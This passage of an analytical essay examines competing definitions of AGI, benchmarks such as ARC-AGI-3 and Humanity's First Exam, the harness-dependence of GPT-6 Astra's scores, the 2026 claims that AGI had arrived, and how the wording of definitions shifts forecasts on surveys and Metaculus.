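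People can agree on every test result and still disagree about which system is AGI. If AGI meant an average of at least 80, only the first system would qualify. If it meant beating the human median on every faculty, only the second would. On the levels scheme, supposing that the same percentiles held for individual tasks, the first system would probably be Expert AGI, because it is at the 90th percentile on most things, and the second would be Competent AGI.

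Whether the weak spot should disqualify the first system depends on which faculty is weak. A system that hears poorly has a weakness in perception, but it resembles a capable person who is hard of hearing. If the weakness is in learning, the system may never get better at a job, no matter how long it does the work, and an employer would notice within weeks.

Most people would also fail a test that required beating the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. Such a high bar may be reasonable, since an employer can cover one worker's weakness with another's strength and may want a single system that can stand in for any of them. But "as capable as people" can mean as capable as a typical person or as capable as a group of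 people with different strengths, and the second bar is far higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem because a system needs full marks on all ten abilities to reach 100%. Their average can still mislead below 100%. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though it couldn't remember a new coworker's name the next day.

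### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills from a little experience, rather than by a list of the skills it has. He considered skill alone poor evidence of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or hand-written rules, as Deep Blue's makers did for chess.

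The ARC-AGI tests follow from this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error.

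ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves each level of ARC-AGI-3 takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

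Scores have risen quickly. The best verified result on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at its launch and 7.78% in July. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the annual contest scored 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and 91.25% in 2026.

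Contest entries run without internet access on modest hardware, so a high score can't simply reflect a large budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using an open-source model on four graphics processors in twelve hours.

A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, though a model that small can't hold a useful conversation on almost any subject. Skill at these puzzles, like skill at chess, is a good sign of general ability in people, but programs can solve some of the puzzles without it.

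ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The definition has stayed the same, and the tests are only samples of "any skill a human can" acquire, though releasing a harder test each time a machine passes the last one looks like the AI effect. Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a sensible stopping point, but it would be awkward to use in a contract or a law because nobody can prove that the next attempt to find such a task will fail.

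### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies also use ability tests to decide what precautions a model needs, which doesn't require deciding whether it is AGI. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Morris and colleagues describe the policy as borrowing from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level pairs certain dangerous abilities with the security and deployment measures required for them.

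The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. A model's biological ability is "High", for example, if the model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels" for similar dangers.

A model can cross one of these thresholds even if its abilities are very uneven. A system that finds and exploits flaws in well-defended computer networks needs safeguards even if it scores at the 5th percentile on hearing and can't remember what it did the day before. A system could also earn all 100 of Hendrycks and colleagues' points without crossing a biological threshold, because a well-educated adult usually can't make a biological weapon.

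A company can also act before it knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A definition of AGI has no obvious equivalent, because no particular action follows from being unable to rule out that a model is AGI.

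General ability still matters to safety because a list of dangers covers only what its writers thought of. Thresholds for automated AI research also involve general ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates self-improvement as High when a model has about the same effect as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is close to an AGI test for one profession. Morris and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by adding tests of dangerous abilities to an AGI benchmark.

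### Leaked questions and helpful software

All of these tests lose value if the model has seen the questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but 30% of a test's questions and answers were in its training data. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private, but this is hard because companies seldom hand over their strongest models, so testers have to send the questions to the company's own computers. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for this "Semi-Private". Contest entrants submit their whole system to run offline, so their questions can be better hidden, but their models are weaker.

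The harness can make an even larger difference than leaked questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with the standard harness and 95.35% with Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because when a game scored below 80, Schema replayed it with the model at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

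OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more modest change that also helped, which was to let the same model keep its reasoning between moves and compress earlier parts of a long game. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

These two changes should be treated differently. Keeping the model's reasoning removes a handicap that people don't have, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Schema provides a strategy that human engineers devised for this kind of game, and Chollet's definition is about working out such strategies for oneself. A fair rule would be to choose the harness before anyone sees the tasks and use the same one for every kind of task. ARC Prize now publishes results for both its standard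 harness and the developers' own settings. It keeps the standard one because it thinks an AGI should be able to work with it, and because companies can then compare models on equal terms.

The harness doesn't account for all of GPT-6 Astra's score. OpenAI's two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but tripling even Sol's higher, public score would give only about 40%. Similar settings took Astra to 99.9%, so the newer model must have contributed a lot. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the harness too much credit.

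### The best answer and the worst

Most tests show how hard a problem a model can solve, but little about how often it fails at easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure this "floor" with questions that need no expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

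Google DeepMind's exam, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original and three variations. The team scored families in two ways. The lenient rule gives credit if the model succeeds at least once, and the strict rule only if it succeeds every time. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single questions right and 100% of families under the lenient rule, but averaged 85.8% under the strict one. The weakest model's lenient and strict scores were 80 points apart. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% as the best strict score.

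Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped models much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models scored 65.6% on a measure that usually gives credit for one success in three tries.

Reliability matters because real work has many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with errors at random, completes four steps without error 89% of the time, 20 steps 54% of the time and 100 steps only 5% of the time. These figures are a worst case, since a good agent checks its work and corrects some of its errors. Still, a system could have a higher average score than the median person on every faculty and be a worse employee because nobody could predict when it would fail.

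Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. The fair comparison is with people who answer the same families of questions under the strict rule, since people make mistakes too. A person who had to count steaming mugs in picture after picture would probably miscount eventually.

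### Who chooses the tasks and who marks them

Measurement cannot determine which tasks matter, so someone has to decide. One definition listed in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls intelligence "value-dependent cognitive performance". Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, for example, gives hearing, which includes keeping a musical beat, as much weight as mathematics. They reasonably chose equal weights to favour breadth, but other weights are also reasonable. GPT-5 would score 52% instead of 57% if storing memories counted double, and 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double.

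Weighting the tasks in an AGI test requires value judgments. This is a reason to publish the weights, and perhaps to report a range of scores, but not to give up on testing. Definitions based on impressions or revenue also depend on values. A Turing test rewards small talk, and a profit threshold gives more weight to whatever rich customers will pay for. With a list of tasks, critics can at least see the choices and argue about them one at a time.

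The complaint that AI companies mark their own work is harder to answer. Google DeepMind wrote the levels, the ten faculties and *Humanity's First Exam*, and also makes the Gemini models. Aguilera Briones notes that the levels are public but that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision remain tied to DeepMind, with no fixed procedure for changing them. This weakness is more serious in the companies' safety frameworks, because a company that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay a product.

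A test's results don't always favor its developer. The top model on *Humanity's First Exam* came from OpenAI, a rival. Burnell and colleagues also want outside auditors to check both the tests and the scores. But a company can still influence public opinion by choosing which score to announce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, while ARC Prize, which wrote the games and tested the human players, published both.

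## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". It argued that large language models already have general intelligence if we judge them the way we judge each other.

The commentary defines general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, so a chess program lacks it. Depth means performing strongly in those domains. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so they show how much breadth and depth is enough. That is well short of perfection, since an excellent lawyer may be hopeless at algebra.

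The rest of the argument is that we should judge machines by their behavior, as we judge people. We cannot observe a colleague's understanding directly or know what it is like to be her, but we credit her with general intelligence because of what she says and does. On this view, language models now show comparable breadth and depth, and demanding flawless or superhuman answers from a machine before calling it intelligent is a double standard.

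This is a good answer to the AI effect because it sets the standard before anyone examines the machine. But the commentary gives examples of "enough" rather than a threshold, so the verdict depends partly on the reader's impression, even though the definition is about ability. Two readers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model resembles the examples closely enough.

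The inference also assumes that skills go together in machines as they do in people, which chess programs have already shown to be an unsafe assumption. A defender of the commentary could reply that models have shown their breadth directly across many domains, so nobody has to infer it from a single skill. This reply works for abilities that a short test can measure, but less well for abilities such as getting better at a job over several months.

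### Salvaggio's reply

A week later, Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that the argument is circular because it assumes functionalism, the view that a system that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thoughtful person, so in his view that resemblance can't be evidence that the models think.

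This objection is strong when the evidence is that a model *sounds* right, as in most Turing tests. It is much weaker when something other than a reader's impression determines success. Salvaggio concedes this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and says it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can.

His best examples concern experience. He doubts that a model could write a study of police brutality as if it had felt a baton in its back, or that it can offer a lonely person any real presence. He may well be right, but a definition of AGI limited to cognitive work doesn't require experience. He also says that models can pass the bar exam but don't behave as if they know the law in ways that matter to practice, such as valuing truth. That example is about ability, and a functionalist could accept its standard and test it, for instance by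 counting the invented cases in a model's legal briefs.

The two sides also disagree about language. The commentary describes language as humanity's most powerful tool for compressing knowledge about reality, so a system that has mastered it has learnt a great deal about the world. Salvaggio replies that the knowledge appears only when a reader interprets the text. Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who dates AGI to the first language models, goes further than the commentary. According to Musser, he suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language and reasoning can be separated, since someone who loses the ability to speak through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks the two aren't cleanly separate in language models.

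Salvaggio worries that the public will take "AGI" to mean a machine that knows what it knows, and will trust it too much. The experiment by Colombatto and colleagues gives this some support, since people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often.

### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

OpenAI's claims began before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In August, the company's chief futurist suggested that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). On 1 September, Sam Altman discussed the subject in the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but suggested it was "sort of" here.

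Greg Brockman made his claim at the launch two days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he linked the start of the AGI era to "computer use", the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but now thought it had come in pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

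Brockman came closest to a definition before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing", but said the real question was whether a system operates as one would expect of a real AI, which can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. This is a capability-based definition, and someone could test it by giving Astra a job for a month and checking whether it improved.

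Later in the same interview he used a different standard, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That milestone depends on people's impressions, so checking it would require a poll. He loosened the standard further when he told journalists to let readers decide whether Astra qualified, because Astra could then be AGI for one reader and not for another.

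OpenAI's written definitions don't settle the matter either. Besides the definition in its charter, the company has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this meant, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory.

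Jensen Huang gave no definition of AGI. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reproduces his three-line post of 6 September, in which he credits more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chip systems with Astra's training, declares that AGI has arrived, and announces that another 400,000 chips are coming online. Huang sells those chips, so he has an interest in the claim. That doesn't make him wrong, but his post contains nothing that anyone could check against a definition.

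OpenAI did apply a written threshold to Astra that week, for cybersecurity. Fried reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework, which means it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. The claim about AGI was not tied to a comparable threshold and had no consequences.

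### Astra's results

On 10 September the AGI Society published a review that compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Its best evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

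The higher score came from playing efficiently as well as finishing the games. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This is fairly good evidence that it was working out rules it hadn't seen before.

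Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that The Next Web's launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's 7.8%.

The same article points out that even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the harness that preserves its work, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. This is probably because the first harness also keeps a compressed record of the game so far. If so, having that record helped Astra more than additional reasoning about each move.

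ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires humanlike efficiency, so whether Astra qualifies depends partly on how efficiency is measured. Astra was more efficient than people in moves but not in money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $13 per game, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid its players. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI.

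ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by 17 November five models besides Astra, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had scored at least 96% on ARC-AGI-3. If that score were enough to qualify a model as AGI, there would have been six AGIs within eleven weeks. These results fit Brockman's remark about bits and pieces better than Huang's announcement of a single arrival.

Astra's other results vary widely. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which both test agents on practical work.

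It is hard to tell from these percentages whether AGI has arrived without comparing them with human scores. Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and no single person would come close because specialists in many fields wrote the questions. But 41.4% on practical tasks might be far below what a careful office worker would score. Definitions such as DeepMind's levels depend on how many people a system outperforms, not on the share of questions it answers correctly.

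The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other models' work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. So the strongest evidence for AGI at OpenAI that week came from the internal model, which the public couldn't use and which Brockman and Huang weren't discussing.

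### The tests that Astra hasn't taken

The AGI Society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain.

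Other tests on the Society's list require more than a chat window. The coffee test requires a body. The Employment Test, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed, requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and no score on a set of puzzles can substitute for that ability.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that a system that could do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

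Many people can do some of the ten tasks, such as following and summarising the plot of a new film. Others are professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. Three are far harder: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system needs eight of the ten, so it must complete at least one of these three.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, therefore accuses Marcus of raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence, especially as he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the ability of a well-educated adult. Its criticism of the three hardest tasks is fair, but it is unfair to suggest that Marcus raised the bar in response to Astra, because he and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, before that definition came out.

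Astra's published results are most relevant to two of the ten tasks. One is translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra did for the Navier–Stokes proof. The other is learning a new video game quickly, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than commercial ones. The book and the screenplay would need human judges, so even this sceptical test relies partly on impressions.

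Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, proposed a simpler check, which was to look for trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find some. Even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since made some mistakes on Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, which gives him some support. But Walsh was assessing whether Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and a definition that requires most of them would allow some silly mistakes.

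Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", tried Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His description doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, because Astra might do only part of what he can do, and AGI requires most or all of it.

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones approached the problem from the other side, in June, by scoring the definitions rather than a model. The framework rates each family of definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

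1. Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth across domains that the claimant can't choose afterwards?
3. Is it explicit about whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit, which doesn't affect the scores, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

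Only the task-performance family could certify the claim that current systems are AGI, and it had the worst ratings, with four lows and one partial. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families, which didn't certify it, had three highs each.

The claim's comparison with a "well-educated adult" is less demanding than it sounds because it includes only the tasks on which the system wins. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult but require a match on every ability, so a system can satisfy the claim without meeting their definition.

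The choice of criteria explains some of this result, since a rubric that rewards breadth and a precise comparison group will favour strict definitions. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and admits that independent raters still need to repeat it. Part of the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and is now badly out of date. For example, the skill-acquisition verdict cited a best contest score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize now lists GPT-6 at 95%.

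Aguilera Briones considers the objection that strict definitions set the bar so high that no useful system could pass. The reply is that this may be a good reason to choose a looser definition, but that people should argue for that choice openly and say who benefits from it, which Brockman and Huang did not do.

### Astra under each kind of definition

On the day Brockman made his claim, only selected organisations could use Astra, so there was almost no use to count under an adoption-based definition. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT had about a billion users, but they were using older models. He also doubted that people who treat a chatbot as a search engine benefit much from a more intelligent one.

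OpenAI didn't supply the evidence needed to show that it had met the charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work.

Memory is the most likely obstacle to Astra counting as AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Unlike Brockman, they wouldn't give it credit for remembering things by writing notes.

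| Kind of definition | Rule | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression-based | Judges can't tell it from a person in a text chat | Probably met, but untested | Older models passed with a persona prompt; the AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models |
| Impression-based | Most people consider it AGI | Unknown | Brockman and Huang say yes, Marcus and Walsh disagree |
| Adoption-based | A billion users | Met before Astra came out | Brockman's figure for ChatGPT, in Stratechery |
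| Adoption-based | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not shown | OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and expected no annual profit until 2029 |
| Adoption-based | World economy grows by 10% a year | Not met | Normal growth is about 3%, and Astra has been out for three months |
| Capability-based | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | 41.4% and 59.3% on tests of practical work; no GDPval result at launch |
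| Capability-based | At least matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Arguable | Very strong in mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but few results include a human comparison |
| Capability-based | Matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Not shown, and doubtful | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025, with nothing for storing memories |
| Capability-based | Learns any skill as efficiently as people do | Met on ARC-AGI-3, open beyond it | 99.9%, with fewer moves than people on 96% of levels; ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI |

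## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

If AGI is defined as an AI product with a billion users, there is nothing left to forecast, because ChatGPT already has about that many. Forecasts based on stricter definitions range from 2027 to the middle of this century, and AI researchers in one well-known survey gave a date in the next century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the rest comes from people using "AGI" to mean different events.

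### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

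Other researchers in the same survey forecast "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave even odds of reaching it by 2116, 69 years later.

These should be nearly the same event. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do the jobs too. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the forecasts shouldn't include a delay for deployment, even though factories took a long time to benefit from electricity.

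The wording is a more likely explanation. Before researchers gave a date for full automation, they considered occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. A task also sounds short, with a clear end, while a job brings to mind years of responsibility for other people.

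*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported this gap, based on 352 researchers' answers to similar questions. Their forecasts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. The 2023 survey asked some researchers for the year by which an event would be 50% likely and others for its probability within a fixed number of years. The second format tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a later date than the usually quoted 2047. Combining them is reasonable if both questions imperfectly measure the same belief,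 but the survey didn't ask anyone the combined question.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in one year, they are a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer now, after three more years of progress.

### What the Metaculus questions require

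Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can submit a probability or a date, and the site combines the answers. Its two main questions about AGI are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, written by the user Anthony (2020), and Metaculus' more demanding *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each has four written resolution criteria, and a single system must meet all four. A copy of the second question on Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces its criteria in full.

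| Question | Condition | Depends on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Judges' impressions | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to | Measured ability | Reportedly met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Measured ability | Reportedly met |
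| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Measured ability | Reportedly not met as of February |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Judges' impressions | Not shown |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari with robotic hands, following instructions | Measured ability, though someone must call the result satisfactory | Not shown |
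| General | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Measured ability | Average met, weakest subjects less clear |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Measured ability | Developers rarely report it |

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick said in February that AI had met three of the four weak conditions, leaving only the Atari game. He counted GPT-4.5's Turing test result as meeting the first. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. If so, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate falls short, since most of its judges made small talk.

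The Loebner Prize ended in 2019 and had no judges that year, so someone has to decide whether a system would have won it. The Atari condition has a clear answer, but only once someone runs the test and publishes the result.

This may be why the forecast for weakly general AI has moved so little while models have improved so much. In January 2025 the median date on Metaculus was December 2026. By October 2025 it was October 2027, and in late October 2026 it was September 2027, nine months later than the January 2025 forecast. The median for general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 a year later and April 2030 in early December 2026.

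In late October 2026, forecasters gave about a one in four chance that a weakly general system had arrived by 23 September. Forecasters can be unsure whether AGI has arrived even after it has, if they are unsure what counts as AGI.

Other forecasts on the site show how much "general AI" depends on its list of conditions. The median forecast was that superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by about 28 months. That would put it in January 2030, ten months before the October median for general AI. This comparison is rough, because different people answered each question and medians can't simply be added. The order makes more sense if forecasters expect the robot and its model car to lag behind the rest of AI.

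Small groups on Metaculus have also forecast that, five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year and 39.7% of Americans will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% now. On these forecasts, growth would still be below Nadella's 10% benchmark five years after Metaculus had declared AGI, and most of today's workers would still be needed.

The general AI question can resolve without a demonstration, either on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the four criteria or on a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. Brockman's remarks about GPT-6 Astra don't qualify, because he said nothing about the criteria. But if OpenAI announced that a model met all four, forecasters would have to predict whether people would believe the company.

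### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) requires each of three judges to interview three people and one computer by text, for two hours apiece. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.

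The computer must meet two conditions, both of which depend on the judges' impressions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

This is much harder than the five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won, and real people could fail it. In Jones and Bergen's two-party test, judges took real people for human 66% of the time. If three independent judges each judged people to be human at that rate, a real person would convince at least two of them only about 73% of the time, not counting any ranking requirement.

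Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor. As of October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. Its rules require the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce that Kurzweil has won. The two sites have different users, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that even if a machine could pass the test, Kurzweil wouldn't win unless someone organised at least 72 hours of interviews.

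### Why four conditions take longer than one

Requiring several conditions lowers the odds quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a definition of AGI has four independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of being met by a given year. The chance that all four are met by then is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

Suppose one of the four conditions is a Turing test, and someone finds a persona prompt that gets an existing model through it. That condition is now certain, so the chance of meeting all four rises from about 13% to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The AGI forecast has risen by two-thirds, even though the model is no more capable than before.

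The definition also changes the forecast date. If each unmet condition independently has a 20% chance of being met each year, a given condition has a 50% chance of being met within about 3.1 years. For all four to have a 50% chance of being met, each must be 84% likely, which takes about 8.2 years. If the Turing test has already been passed, the remaining three take about 7.1 years, so the prompt has brought "AGI" forward by a little over a year.

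In practice, the conditions aren't independent, because the same progress in AI helps with most of them. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has a 90% chance of being met if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. Each still has a 60% chance overall. But all four are met in 66% of the fast futures and fewer than 1% of the slow ones, so the overall chance of meeting all four is about 33%, instead of the 13% for independent conditions. The persona prompt then raises it to only about 38%. If the conditions were perfectly correlated, the chance of meeting all four would be 60%, and the prompt would make no difference.

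The Metaculus conditions are correlated, so a forecaster who multiplies their separate probabilities will get a date that is too late. Looking only at a typical condition gives a date that is too early, because all of the conditions must be met. Assembling the model Ferrari is probably the condition least correlated with the others, because a company can improve at exams and programming for years without building a better robot hand.

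### Researchers replaced, or professionals outperformed

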